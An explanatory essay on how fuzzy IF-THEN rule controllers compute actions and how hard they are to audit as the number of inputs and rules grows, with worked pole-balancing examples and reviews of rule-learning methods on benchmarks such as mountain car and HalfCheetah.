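# Auditing fuzzy rule-based policies as learned controllers grow more complex

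## How a fuzzy controller works and what auditing it means

A fuzzy controller is a computer program that controls a machine using IF-THEN rules whose conditions can be partly true. A typical rule is "IF the room is cold THEN turn the heater high." If the room is cold to degree 0.6, the rule has a weight of 0.6 in the decision, whereas an ordinary program would treat the room as either cold or not and either run the rule or skip it. Engineers have used fuzzy controllers in cement kilns, subway trains, washing machines and cameras since the 1970s.

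A fuzzy controller is one kind of policy, which in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) means a function that maps the state a controller observes to the action it takes. Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, define a policy as a map from states to probability distributions over actions, but a fuzzy controller usually gives the same action whenever the state is the same. Many policies trained today are neural networks with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and Kungurtsev and colleagues argue that such opaque models cannot give users or regulators formal guarantees of safety. They propose combining learning with planning and physical models. Fuzzy rules are an older response to the same problem, since a person may be able to check a policy written as sentences by reading it. How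 well that works depends on how the controller computes an action from the rules, so this section explains the arithmetic first.

### From a measurement to a degree

Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, introduced the fuzzy set, a class in which each thing has a grade of membership between 0 and 1, assigned by a membership function. Lee (1990), in the survey *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, gives the speed of a car as an example. "Slow" means below about 40 miles per hour, "medium" means close to 55, and "fast" means above about 70. A car going 48 is somewhat slow and somewhat medium.

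The word "slow" is a linguistic label for the reader. The machine computes with the curve, so swapping the words "slow" and "fast" throughout the program, without changing the curves, would not change how the car drives.

A rule pairs a condition built from labels (the antecedent) with an action (the consequent). A controller's rules make up its rule base. The degree to which a rule's antecedent holds in a given state is the rule's firing strength. When an antecedent has two parts joined by AND, the designer chooses how to combine their degrees, usually by taking the smaller one or multiplying them.

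### Four rules for a pole

A pole is hinged to a cart, and a controller keeps it upright by pushing the cart left or right. The controller's inputs are the pole's angle (positive when the pole leans right) and its angular speed (positive when the pole swings right). Each input has two labels, "negative" and "positive". For the angle, the membership function of "positive" rises in a straight line from 0 at 10 degrees left to 1 at 10 degrees right, and that of "negative" is 1 minus this value. The membership functions for speed have the same shape, but run from −50 to +50 degrees per second.

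Now suppose the pole leans 4 degrees to the right and swings right at 10 degrees per second. Its angle is 0.3 "negative" and 0.7 "positive"; its speed is 0.4 "negative" and 0.6 "positive". (In plain English, a pole leaning right does not have a negative angle at all. The labels already fit their curves a little loosely.) With multiplication for AND, the four rules come out like this:

| Angle | Angular speed | Force on the cart | Firing strength | Strength × force |
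|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | −10 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | −1.2 |
| negative | positive | 0 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0 |
| positive | negative | 0 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0 |
| positive | positive | +10 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | +4.2 |

The controller averages the consequents, weighting each by its firing strength:

output = sum of (firing strength × consequent) / sum of firing strengths

Here that is (−1.2 + 0 + 0 + 4.2) / 1 = +3, so the cart gets a push of 3 to the right, although no rule in the table contains a 3.

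A system that works this way is called a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) system, after the three researchers who developed it. Its consequents are constants, as here, or linear functions of the inputs. The firing strengths in the example sum to 1. When they do not, dividing by their sum scales them so that they do, and the scaled strengths are called "normalised".

The older design is the Mamdani system, in which the consequents are fuzzy sets. In the pole example, "push left", "no push" and "push right" can have triangular membership functions centred on −10, 0 and +10, each falling to zero 10 units from its centre. The controller cuts off each triangle at its rule's firing strength, overlays the cut shapes and takes the centre of gravity of the area under their upper outline as the force. If AND takes the smaller of two membership values, the force for the same pole state is about 2.0, compared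 with 1.9 from a TSK system with the same AND.

So three controllers with identically worded rules push with forces of 3, 2.0 and 1.9. All three push to the right, and the difference may not matter much for balancing a pole. But working out the exact force requires knowing the arithmetic as well as the rules.

When the four products in the first controller are multiplied out, most terms cancel, leaving force = 0.5 × angle + 0.1 × angular speed, as long as both inputs stay inside the ranges of their curves. This is a textbook linear controller, and an engineer would find the one line easier to check than the four rules. The cancellation depends on the membership functions being straight lines and the consequents being evenly spaced. With more labels or curved membership functions, the rules don't reduce to such a simple formula.

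### From a steam engine to learned rules

The use of fuzzy sets in control came out of a doctoral project on learning controllers at Queen Mary College, London. In the 1974 thesis *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, Assilian tried the learning controllers of the day on a real machine, a model steam engine, using a computer with 8K of memory. With a human operator as the teacher, the controllers learned far too slowly and converged poorly. Assilian concluded that the real obstacle was that person and machine could not communicate in language, and used Zadeh's fuzzy sets to let them do so. The resulting controller ran the engine about as well as a conventional digital controller that Assilian had designed from a mathematical model of the plant.

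Mamdani and Assilian (1975, reprinted 1999) told the story to a wider audience in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*. They had meant to study how a person might interact with a learning controller, but the rules an operator stated worked so much better than they expected that they made the version without learning their result.

Industry took an interest at once. *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* (Mamdani and Gaines, 1976) collects the papers of a January 1976 workshop, including a report by G. A. Carter and M. J. Hague of the British Steel Corporation on a plant that prepares iron ore for the blast furnace. The controller sets how much water goes into the ore mix, so that air can pass through it evenly. In a trial in autumn 1975, the fuzzy controller cut the variation in the mix's permeability by 40% compared with manual operation, against 33% for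 the plant's existing automatic controller in a similar trial. On a later occasion, the fuzzy controller's reduction was only 23%. Carter and Hague then halved the scale of the fuzzy set for the control action, and the figure rose to 38%. When they doubled the scale, control became ineffective. These are a handful of runs on one noisy plant, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, changing the scale determined whether the controller worked, even though the wording of every rule stayed the same.

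In 1990 Lee listed four ways of getting rules. Engineers could write down what experts said, or deduce rules from records of what skilled operators did, which helps when operators cannot explain what they do. They could also derive the rules from a fuzzy model of the process, or let the controller learn them. Lee found few examples of learning. One was a "self-organising" controller by T. J. Procyk and Mamdani, in which one set of rules created and modified a second set. Another was a model car by Michio Sugeno that could learn to park itself.

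Learning has since become central to fuzzy control. In a learned fuzzy policy, an algorithm adjusts the consequents, and often the membership functions too, until the machine performs well. Nobody stated these rules, so an auditor cannot ask an operator what a rule was for. The labels may also no longer fit their membership functions.

### Small rule bases and the argument over them

The controllers that made fuzzy control's reputation were small. Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, surveyed deployed controllers and found that they typically had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. A Canon autofocus system used 13 rules, and a Mitsubishi air conditioner used 25 for heating and 25 for cooling. No rule's conclusion served as another rule's condition, so every path from sensor to action was one step long.

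Elkan thought that this simplicity explained the success and that the fuzzy logic was inessential. His argument rests on what AI researchers call the credit assignment problem, which is the difficulty of working out which part of a complex system to change when all one knows is that the whole performs badly. A system with 15 rules has few parts to check, and with one-step paths a change has mostly local effects. Because the parameters are continuous numbers, an engineer can also adjust them a little at a time and watch the result of each change. On this view, any numerical rule system with those features would have done as well.

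The journal printed Elkan's article together with a set of replies, several of them angry. Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center objected that the rule bases were small because fuzzy controllers need fewer rules, since each fuzzy label covers a wide range of values and the averaging fills in between the rules. Berenji also pointed to layered controllers, for a helicopter and for a mobile robot, that were not flat lists of rules. Elkan agreed that the averaging was an advantage but doubted that it would help much more as tasks grew complex. Because it blends only a few neighbouring rules at a time, he found it hard to see how it could reduce the knowledge needed for a complex task by more than a factor of ten, while the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. He therefore expected larger fuzzy systems to have the same maintenance problems that large rule-based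 expert systems had already had.

Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, attacks the philosophical side of the argument by rejecting Elkan's distinction between controllers, where fuzzy logic was supposed to work, and expert systems, where it was not. That dispute is about what fuzzy logic is good for. It does not address the number of rules, which is what matters to someone who has to oversee a controller. If the early controllers were easy to understand and repair because they had 15 rules, a controller with 5,000 rules will not be easy to understand just because it is fuzzy.

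### Five tasks for an overseer

"Interpretable" is a vague word, and a rule base can look readable without being much use to the person responsible for the machine. Auditing a policy here means five tasks that person has to do: predicting the action in a given state, tracing an action to the rules behind it, finding a fault before it shows in behaviour, proving that the policy has some property, and correcting one behaviour without disturbing others. Reading a single rule doesn't accomplish any of these tasks, even for the pole controller, which is about as simple as a fuzzy policy gets.

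The first problem is that a reader can't reliably predict the controller's push from one rule. Someone who has read only "IF the angle is positive AND the speed is positive THEN push with +10" would expect a push of 10 for a pole that leans right and swings right, but the push in the worked example is 3. The rule gives the right number only when the pole leans at least 10 degrees and swings at 50 degrees per second or more, because the other three rules don't fire then. In all other cases, the reader also needs the membership functions, the operator used for AND, and every other rule that fires.

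Tracing looks easier because the table already lists each rule's contribution, but a trace must also include the rules that restrained the action. The both-positive rule contributed +4.2, the both-negative rule −1.2 and the other two rules 0. Those two rules still affected the push, because they held 46% of the weight and pulled the average towards zero. Deleting them raises the push from 3 to 5.6. The overseer also can't assume that one rule will dominate. Lee describes a standard layout in which neighbouring membership functions cross at 0.5, so that some dominant rule always fires at 0.5 or more. This holds for the pole when AND takes the smaller of the two values, since the both-positive rule fires at 0.6, but when AND multiplies them the strongest rule reaches only 0.42.

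Suppose the designer forgot the both-negative rule. The three remaining rules are all correct, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the fault. But when the pole leans 8 degrees left and swings left at 40 degrees per second, the controller now pushes the cart right with a force of 0.5 instead of left with a force of 8, and the pole falls. The only way to find this fault on paper is to check the whole rule base for missing combinations of labels.

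In this tiny controller, a test run would expose the gap immediately, since even a balanced pole would get a push of 3.3. With seven labels for each input, the missing rule would affect only one small patch of states, so an audit would be more useful because the fault could otherwise go unnoticed until the machine entered that patch.

It is easy to prove that the force never exceeds 10 in either direction, because a weighted average cannot leave the range of the numbers it averages, though the proof needs all four consequents. Proving that the pole never falls also requires knowing how the pole moves, which the rules do not describe. Engineers worried about this from the start. According to the discussion notes in Mamdani and Gaines, P. H. Hammond complained at the 1976 workshop that fuzzy controllers had no suitable stability theory and that people built them by trial and error. Mamdani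 answered that stability theory always rests on a mathematical model, which is not always exact, and that common-sense rules would not let a system run away. Brian Gaines suggested drawing a map of the states, marking the area each rule controls, and following the system's path across it. W. J. M. Kickert objected that such a map is practical only in two dimensions, while instability becomes important in three or more. Mamdani's answer seems weaker now than it did then, because it relies on the rules being common sense, and learned rules may not be.

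A simplification that is harmless in ordinary logic can change what a fuzzy controller does, which is a further problem for anyone who tries to prove things by reasoning about the rules. This problem is central to Elkan's 1994 article. In ordinary logic, "not (A and not B)" is equivalent to "B, or neither A nor B". Standard fuzzy logic uses the smaller degree for AND, the larger for OR, and 1 minus the degree for NOT. If A holds to the degree 0.2 and B to the degree 0.4, the two expressions come to 0.8 and 0.6. Elkan proved that a fuzzy logic in which they are always equivalent reduces to ordinary two-valued logic. The critics replied, reasonably, that fuzzy logic never accepted the equivalence.

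The case for fuzzy rules is strongest on correction. Mamdani's reply to Elkan compares them with the standard industrial controller, which has three adjustable numbers. Changing any of those numbers alters the controller's response everywhere, while changing one fuzzy rule alters it only in that rule's region and the neighboring regions.

How local a rule change is depends on the labels. Suppose the pole recovers too slowly when it falls to the right, and an engineer raises the both-positive force from 10 to 14. In the worked example, the push increases from 3 to about 4.7. But a perfectly balanced, motionless pole belongs to every label at 0.5, so all four rules fire at 0.25, and the controller now pushes that pole with a force of 1, where before it applied none. With only two labels per input, every rule's region covers nearly the whole range. Finer labels would confine the change to a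 smaller patch of states but require more rules. Seven labels on each of the two inputs allow up to 49 rules, compared with the pole controller's four.

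## How the number of rules grows with the number of inputs

The pole controller's four rules cover every pairing of its labels. A third input with two labels would double the list, since each old rule would split into one version for each new label. If each of d inputs has k fuzzy sets, covering every combination takes

k × k × ... × k (d times) = k^d rules

Engineers call a rule base a grid when its fuzzy sets divide the state space into cells, like the squares on graph paper, with one rule per cell. Extra labels add fairly few rules. Going from three to seven labels per input in a two-input controller raises the count from 9 to 49. Adding inputs, however, causes rule explosion, the exponential growth behind Elkan's doubts about larger fuzzy systems.

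| Inputs | Rules with three sets per input | What the inputs could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | The pole's angle and angular speed |
| 4 | 81 | The same, plus the cart's position and speed |
| 8 | 6,561 | HalfCheetah's positions and angles |
| 17 | 129,140,163 | HalfCheetah's positions, angles and velocities |

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional running robot, is a standard test for learned controllers. According to Gymnasium's documentation page *Half Cheetah*, the controller receives the height and tilt of the front of the body, the angles of six joints, and nine velocities. It returns six torques, one for each powered joint.

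Someone reading one rule per second would need about four years to read 129 million rules. A HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 time steps by default, and at each step one combination of labels fits the state best, so a learner would need at least 129,000 runs for every rule to be the best fit once. A running robot probably never reaches most of the combinations. Rules far from any visited state would keep their initial consequents, and someone reading the rules would see no difference between these and the trained ones.

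A designer can leave out the cells that the machine will never enter, but only if someone knows which cells those are. Hostetter and Chi (2025) report in *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* that most earlier methods for adjusting rules by gradient descent must consider every possible rule. LazyPOP is an exception, because the number of rules it considers depends on the amount of training data.

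### Placing rules where the data are

The main alternative to a grid is to put rules only in the parts of the input space that the machine has visited. *Heuristic design of fuzzy inference systems* (Ojha, Abraham and Snášel, 2019) illustrates both layouts with two inputs. In the grid, two fuzzy sets on each axis make four cells. In the alternative, three clusters of data points make three rules, and each cluster projects its own fuzzy set onto each axis.

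Cui, Wu and Xu used the common k-means method in *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks* (2021). The designer picks a number of rules, say 16, and the algorithm places 16 centres among the recorded states. It assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until the centres stop moving. Each centre becomes a rule of the form "IF the height is near this value AND the tilt is near that value AND ...", with one condition per input. Training then adjusts the centres, widths and consequents together.

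The designer can now choose the number of rules freely, so a controller can have 16 rules with two inputs or with 17. But each rule gets longer as inputs are added, and for HalfCheetah each has 17 conditions. In *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019) list this length as a reason why high-dimensional rules are hard to interpret. They also warn that the clusters become less trustworthy with more inputs, especially when different inputs matter in different clusters. If the front foot's speed matters only while that foot is on the ground, a distance measure that always gives that speed the same weight will group some states by a speed that doesn't matter.

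Clustering also changes the rules' vocabulary. In a three-set grid for HalfCheetah, all 129 million rules use the same 51 fuzzy sets, so "fast" has one meaning per input. Sixteen clustered rules have 16 × 17 = 272 fuzzy sets, because each rule has its own set for each of the 17 inputs. Varshney and Torra (2022), in *Literature Review of the Recent Trends and Applications*, describe rules with private fuzzy sets as "semantic free", more expressive but without a shared vocabulary.

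With a grid, an auditor can list the label combinations and look for a missing one, as with the forgotten rule for the pole. Clustering also removes this check, because clustered rules have no such list. The usual bell-shaped (Gaussian) membership functions never reach zero, so in a state unlike anything in the data, every rule fires very weakly, and normalising scales up the strengths so that they sum to 1. The controller then acts with no outward sign that none of its rules fits the state.

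### Counting the adjustable numbers

Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2016), in *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies*, list the parameters of a fuzzy controller with one output and constant consequents. Each rule has a centre and a width for each of D inputs, plus its consequent, for a total of 2D + 1 parameters. A controller with C rules therefore has (2D + 1) × C parameters, plus one for the slope of the function that keeps the output between −1 and 1. With two rules and four inputs, the total is 19 parameters, and with 16 rules and 17 inputs it is 561.

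HalfCheetah needs six outputs, and designers often prefer linear consequents, in which each rule computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. That takes 18 coefficients per rule for each output:

- conditions: 16 rules × 17 inputs × 2 = 544
- consequents: 16 rules × 6 outputs × 18 = 1,728
- total: 2,272

For comparison, *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) examines a HalfCheetah policy that is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. A network of that shape has 71,942 weights and biases, about 32 times as many numbers as the fuzzy controller, though the fuzzy controller's smaller size doesn't show that it could run as well. The fuzzy controller is also not as short as the pole controller, since each of its 16 rules contains 142 numbers, three-quarters of which are unlabeled coefficients.

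Wu and colleagues set out the conditions under which a TSK system computes the same function as a radial basis function network, a neural network whose units respond to how close the input is to a stored centre. The fuzzy system must have constant consequents, Gaussian membership functions of equal width within each rule, and multiplication for AND. The network must have one unit per rule and combine the units' outputs in the same way as the fuzzy system combines its rules' outputs. The arithmetic is then identical, so any advantage for an auditor has to come from the labels or from having few rules.

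### What the approximation theorems guarantee

Fuzzy systems are "universal approximators", meaning that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance, some rule base stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the range. The number of rules may have to grow without limit as the tolerance shrinks, so this result does not guarantee that a rule base of practical size can replace a given continuous policy.

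With a grid of rules, the number needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, and the desired action changes by at most L × h when no input moves by more than h. Each input has triangular fuzzy sets spaced h apart, each falling to zero at its neighbours' centres, and each rule gives the desired action at its own centre. In any state, only rules centred within h on every input can fire, so their actions and the weighted average of those actions are wrong by at most L × h. A spacing of ε/L therefore keeps the error within ε, and requires about L/ε sets per input and about (L/ε)^d rules for d inputs. Halving ε multiplies the number of rules by about 4 for two inputs and by about 131,000 for 17.

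Kosko (1998), in *Global Stability of Generalized Additive Fuzzy Systems*, argues that a designer with a fixed number of rules should put them at the peaks and troughs of the target function, but that even these optimal rules do not prevent exponential growth in the number of rules as inputs are added. Growth can fall to linear if the designer knows the exact form of the function and builds it into the fuzzy sets, but Kosko notes that a designer who knew the function would not need to approximate it.

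Universal approximation fails if the number of rules is fixed and only their parameters can vary. Moser proved this for Sugeno controllers in *Sugeno controllers with a bounded number of rules are nowhere dense* (1999), and Tikk, Baranyi and Patton proved it for Takagi-Sugeno models with a restricted number of components in *Polytopic and TS models are nowhere dense in the approximation model space* (2002). The functions that, say, 16 rules can compute under all possible settings are nowhere dense in the space of continuous functions, much as a line drawn on a sheet of paper is nowhere dense in the sheet. Every disc on the paper, however small, contains a smaller disc that the line misses. Tuning the parameters can only change which of these functions the controller computes.

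Showing that a set is nowhere dense does not establish how large the approximation errors are. The whole numbers are nowhere dense among the real numbers, yet every real number lies within one half of a whole number. A few rules may also represent a particular policy exactly, as four rules did for the pole's linear controller. And a control task rarely requires one exact function, since many different policies may keep a pole up and a small error in the push often does no harm. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee that 16 rules will be enough, but they leave open whether 16 are enough for HalfCheetah.

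Tikk, Kóczy and Gedeon (2003), in *A survey on universal approximation and its limits in soft computing techniques*, point out that neural networks also need a number of parts with no upper limit, in this case hidden neurons. The number needed for a given accuracy, they add, can't be worked out without some information about how smooth the target is, which L provided in the grid calculation. In practice, a network can grow without losing what people chose it for, but people chose the fuzzy controller because they could read it, and more rules make it harder to read.

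### Does a flat list of rules have to explode?

Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, attributes the growth in the number of rules to the flat structure of rule bases. Each rule covers one small, roughly rectangular region of the inputs, and a flat list has no good way to exploit inputs that act independently of each other. Suppose the right action is the sum of one term that depends on x and another that depends on y. With seven fuzzy sets for each input, 7 + 7 = 14 numbers could describe the two terms, but a grid needs 49 rules. Hüllermeier expects clustering the rules to help little, with growth still exponential or almost so.

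Rules can exploit independence a little by leaving an input out. Hüllermeier quotes eight expert rules for the colour yield of dyed polyester, one of which reads, in effect, "IF the temperature is high AND the dye concentration is low THEN the yield is medium", whatever the dyeing time. The labels allow 12 combinations, but the eight rules cover only nine. Some rules also overlap. At medium temperature, high concentration and short time, one rule gives a high yield and another a medium one. Gaps and overlaps already occur with three inputs in this textbook example, so auditors can't expect to spot them by eye with 17.

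Splitting the function is the more thorough remedy. If f(x, y, z) can be written as g(x, h(y, z)), two rule bases with two inputs each can replace one with three. With seven fuzzy sets per variable, this reduces the number of rules from 343 to 98. However, Hüllermeier doubts that such layered systems are easy to design or read.

The argument is convincing for grids and for functions we know nothing about, but it predicts less about particular control tasks, because good policies for them can be much simpler than the worst case. In *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2018) tested fuzzy policies on a simulated industrial plant with 180 state inputs. A grid with three fuzzy sets per input would need 3¹⁸⁰ rules, or about 10⁸⁶. They got adequate performance from two rules for each of the three actions,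 with two inputs per rule. In their experience, industrial controllers often need only a small subset of the available sensors. The 180 inputs make the result look more impressive than it is, because they are six measurements repeated over 30 time steps, and neighbouring readings presumably carry much the same information.

In Hein and colleagues' other test, the controller had to swing a pole up from any angle and balance it. This task requires all four inputs, so a designer can't reduce the number of rules by dropping an input, and a grid with three fuzzy sets per input has 81 rules. Ten training runs with two rules each reached a median penalty of 47.05 on a learned model of the cart and pole. A penalty of about 50 or less meant success from more than 99% of starting states. Hein and colleagues suspected that the tuning had partly exploited errors in the model, so the figure may somewhat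 overstate how well the controllers perform.

Two rules can do this because they need not be local in Hüllermeier's sense. When two Gaussian rules have matching widths, the balance between them depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs, so each rule governs everything on one side of a tilted boundary. The number of rules also depends on how the controller learns. Gevaert, Peck and Saeys (2022), in *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, note that fuzzy controllers often need many rules even for fairly simple tasks. When they instead trained compact controllers to imitate a neural policy, two to six rules nearly matched its performance on three standard tasks. For those tasks, at least, a large rule base would have been due more to the training method than to the difficulty of the problem.

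Locomotion is the most awkward case for the flat-structure argument, because the policies have many inputs and use all of them. Mania, Guy and Recht trained purely linear policies on the benchmark family that includes HalfCheetah in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018). The policies learned from as little experience as the best methods of the time. Recht reports in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the method achieved state-of-the-art results on all of those tasks once it rescaled the inputs. A linear policy is a TSK system with a single rule. For HalfCheetah, that rule has six weighted sums of 17 inputs, or 108 numbers if each sum includes a constant.

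This rule base has only one rule, the fewest possible, but an auditor can't read it as a sentence because the rule always applies and so has no condition or labels. Predicting a torque means adding up 17 products, and tracing a prediction means comparing their sizes. Changing a coefficient to correct the robot's behaviour in one posture also changes its behaviour in nearly every other posture. Mamdani found the same fault in the standard industrial controller.

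## Ways of keeping a rule base small

Designers who find a linear policy too hard to read look for a small set of conditional rules instead. They can search directly for a few rules, use rules that leave out most of the inputs, or split a large rule base into several small ones.

### Learning a few rules directly

Hein and colleagues designed their particle-swarm method for plants where it would be dangerous to let a half-trained controller experiment, so the method learns from recorded data. In the cart-pole tests, they recorded how the cart and pole responded to random pushes, then trained neural networks to predict how a push would change the state. Together the networks act as a simulator. The engineer chooses the number of rules, and the swarm searches for good centres, widths and consequents.

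Each particle in the swarm is one complete policy, stored as a list of numbers. The program runs every policy in the simulator from a fixed set of starting states and adds up the rewards. It then shifts each list a little, partly in the direction of its last shift, partly towards the particle's best list so far, and partly towards its neighbours' best. If the best policy is still poor after 1,000 rounds, the engineer adds rules and starts again.

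Two rules were enough to balance a pole and to solve mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. Swinging the pole up from below took at least four rules in this study, although two were enough in the group's 2018 experiments.

A shortcut in the earlier study may explain the difference. The cart-pole task is symmetric, so Hein and colleagues let the swarm search for half of the rules and made the other half by reversing the signs of the centres and consequents. For two mirrored rules with centres c and −c, equal widths σ, and consequents o and −o, the weighted average of the consequents works out to

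o × tanh(z), where z = the sum over all inputs of (c × input / σ²)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1, so two mirrored rules amount to a linear controller with a soft limit on its output. Such a controller can balance a pole that is already nearly upright but is probably too simple to swing one up. The 2018 search also ran for ten times as many rounds.

A later comparison on the balancing task also suggests that the two rules do little more than a linear controller would. Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, gave eight methods the same 10,000 recorded steps. On the benchmark's true dynamics, a policy with two fuzzy rules had a penalty of 2.72. A linear equation found by a different algorithm had a penalty of 2.73:

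force = 6.98 × angle + 2 × angular speed + cart position + 0.94 × cart speed

Using four or six rules lowered the median penalty only to 2.69. For this task, an auditor could ask for the equation instead of the rules and lose almost no performance. The comparison doesn't show which is easier to understand, because Hein, Limmer and Runkler assumed that fuzzy rules and short equations are interpretable and then looked for the best policy of each kind.

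The 2016 study has better evidence that a small rule base helps an auditor. One balancing policy scored well from all the test states, but when Hein and colleagues plotted its two rules, they saw that it would fail with the pole upright and motionless and the cart at position 2.3, just short of the end of the track at 2.4. One rule would dominate and push the cart further out. The training runs had all started between −0.5 and 0.5, so the policy's good score did not reveal the problem.

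Auditing is meant to find faults like this one, but finding it took knowledge of the machine as well as the rules. In the middle of the track, an outward push makes sense because it tips the pole inwards and the cart can then follow it back. The textbook linear controller in the 2020 comparison would also push outwards, with a force of about 6.4 at position 2.3. So a rule that is sensible over most of the track becomes dangerous near the end, with no change in its wording.

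Tracing an action is harder, even with four rules. The swing-up policy consists of two rules and their mirror images. The two rules both accelerate the cart to the right. One applies when the cart is on the left and moving further left while the pole falls to the right. The other applies when the cart is between the centre and the right and the pole is hanging down. No rule covers an upright pole over the centre of the track. The policy keeps the pole there because all four rules fire to some degree and their outputs balance out. Reading the rules one by one therefore explains how the policy swings the pole up, but not how it keeps the pole upright.

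An auditor also has to worry about the simulator. With 1,000 or 10,000 recorded steps of the balancing task, the simulator's neural networks wrongly predicted that a cart could escape from a failed state and start balancing again. The swarm found policies that exploited this error. They looked good in the simulator, but on the true dynamics their penalties were about 9.0 and 3.3 respectively, when anything up to about 1.5 counted as success. Bringing the penalty down to 1.3 took 100,000 steps. A neural method that did not train in the simulator reached 1.35 with 1,000 steps, so the readable policy needed far more data for this task.

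The swarm also did not find a good policy every time. With 10,000 recorded steps of the swing-up task, ten runs with four rules averaged a penalty of 53.8, slightly worse than the success threshold of about 50. The policy that Hein and colleagues selected, however, reached 34.0.

### Searching for compactness as well as performance

With the swarm method, the engineer chooses the number of rules. In *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2023) instead used an evolutionary algorithm to find how much each addition to a rule base improves performance. They called the program Fuzzy MoCoCo and tested it on mountain car.

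The program evolves two populations, one of fuzzy sets and one of rule bases. It stores a rule base as a row of entries, one for each cell of the grid. Each entry holds either one action or a blank, so two rules can't contradict each other. To score a candidate, the program pairs it with members of the other population and runs the resulting policies. It favours policies that no other policy beats on both reward and complexity (the number of filled cells). It also merges cells that share an action into longer rules with "or" in them.

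Over thirty runs, with grids from two by two to five by five, performance improved up to five filled cells and then stopped improving. The best policy filled five of the 16 cells in a four-by-four grid, which gives three rules:

- IF the car is left AND its velocity is low THEN push left.
- IF the car is far left, left or far right AND its velocity is high THEN push right.
- IF the car is right AND its velocity is very high THEN push right.

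The car took about 96.2 steps on average to get out of the valley, compared with about 96 for a near-optimal policy that Bishop and colleagues computed on a very fine grid. The rules are about as readable as a learned policy gets, but the labels are easy to misread. Velocity is positive when the car moves right, so "low" means the car is rolling left, though most people would take it to mean slow.

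The eleven blank cells deserve an auditor's attention. For example, when the car is high on the right-hand slope and rolling quickly back to the left, none of the three rules fires, so the policy has no action. During training, the program counted reaching such a state as a failure, so good policies avoid these states, at least from the 30 starting positions used for scoring. All 30 were near the valley floor with the car at rest, and an outside push could still put the car in a state that no rule covers. The gap is at least visible on paper, which it would not be with Gaussian rules.

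A blank cell is also easy to misread, because neighbouring fuzzy sets overlap and rules from adjacent cells can fire there. Bishop and colleagues explain that "right" is missing from the second rule because, on the steep lower part of the right-hand slope, a car whose velocity is merely high lacks the momentum to reach the top by pushing right. The policy still pushes right in much of that blank cell, because when the velocity lies between the peaks of "high" and "very high", the only rules that can fire in that part of the valley are the two that push right.

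Fuzzy MoCoCo gives the reader a shorter rule base but does not make the search smaller, because each row still has one entry for every cell. That is manageable with two inputs, but HalfCheetah has 17, and with three labels per input each row would have 129 million entries.

### Leaving inputs out

In the swarm method, every rule has a condition for every input, even irrelevant ones. In 2018, Hein and colleagues developed a second method, fuzzy genetic programming reinforcement learning (FGPRL), which selects the inputs each rule uses.

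Genetic programming represents each policy as a tree, with branches for the rules, smaller branches for their conditions, and numbers and inputs at the tips. FGPRL starts with 1,000 policies and scores them in a learned simulator, as the swarm method does. It makes 45% of the next generation by swapping branches between pairs of good policies. Another 5% are unchanged copies, 10% are copies with slightly altered numbers, and 40% are new random policies. It swaps only branches of the same type, so a condition can't end up where a number belongs. If a rule tests the same input twice, it removes the repetition. After 10,000 generations, a particle swarm fine-tunes the numbers in the best policies.

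Because a condition is a branch, the program can drop an input from one rule and keep it in another. It also returns the best policy it has found at each level of complexity, so engineers can see how much performance they would lose by choosing a simpler policy.

Complexity here is a weighted count in which each rule adds 10 points, each condition 5, each consequent 1, and each output's slope parameter 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a choice, and they affect whether the search tends to produce many short rules or a few long ones. One extra rule adds as many points as two extra conditions, before counting its consequent, but nobody has established that readers find the two equally hard to understand.

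The main test was the industrial benchmark, the simulated plant with 180 state inputs. Hein and colleagues built it to be about as hard to control as a real plant such as a gas turbine, with noise, delayed effects and hidden variables. The policy adjusts velocity, gain and shift to keep down fatigue and the consumption of resources such as fuel, with fatigue counting three times as much.

For comparison, the researchers also ran the swarm method, which needs a starting list of inputs. They computed near-optimal actions with a slow planning program and ranked the inputs by how much information each carried about those actions. With two inputs per rule, the swarm method scored about −5700 at a complexity of 129. FGPRL scored −5635 at a complexity of 94 (scores closer to zero are better).

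The scores differ by only about 1%, and both come from the learned simulator. The difference in size matters more. The weights imply that the policy at 129 has six rules with twelve conditions in total, while the one at 94 has six rules with only five, so at least one of its rules has no condition and applies in every state. The swarm method's simplest policy, with one condition in each of six rules, had one more condition than the FGPRL policy but did not perform adequately. This suggests that performance depends heavily on picking the right inputs for each rule.

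If no rule uses a particular sensor, an auditor can prove without arithmetic that a fault in that sensor can't change the action. The drawback is that the policy can't respond to anything that only that sensor would reveal. In the 2020 balancing comparison, an FGPRL policy that used three of the four inputs had a penalty of 3.30, about a fifth worse than the two-rule policy that used all four.

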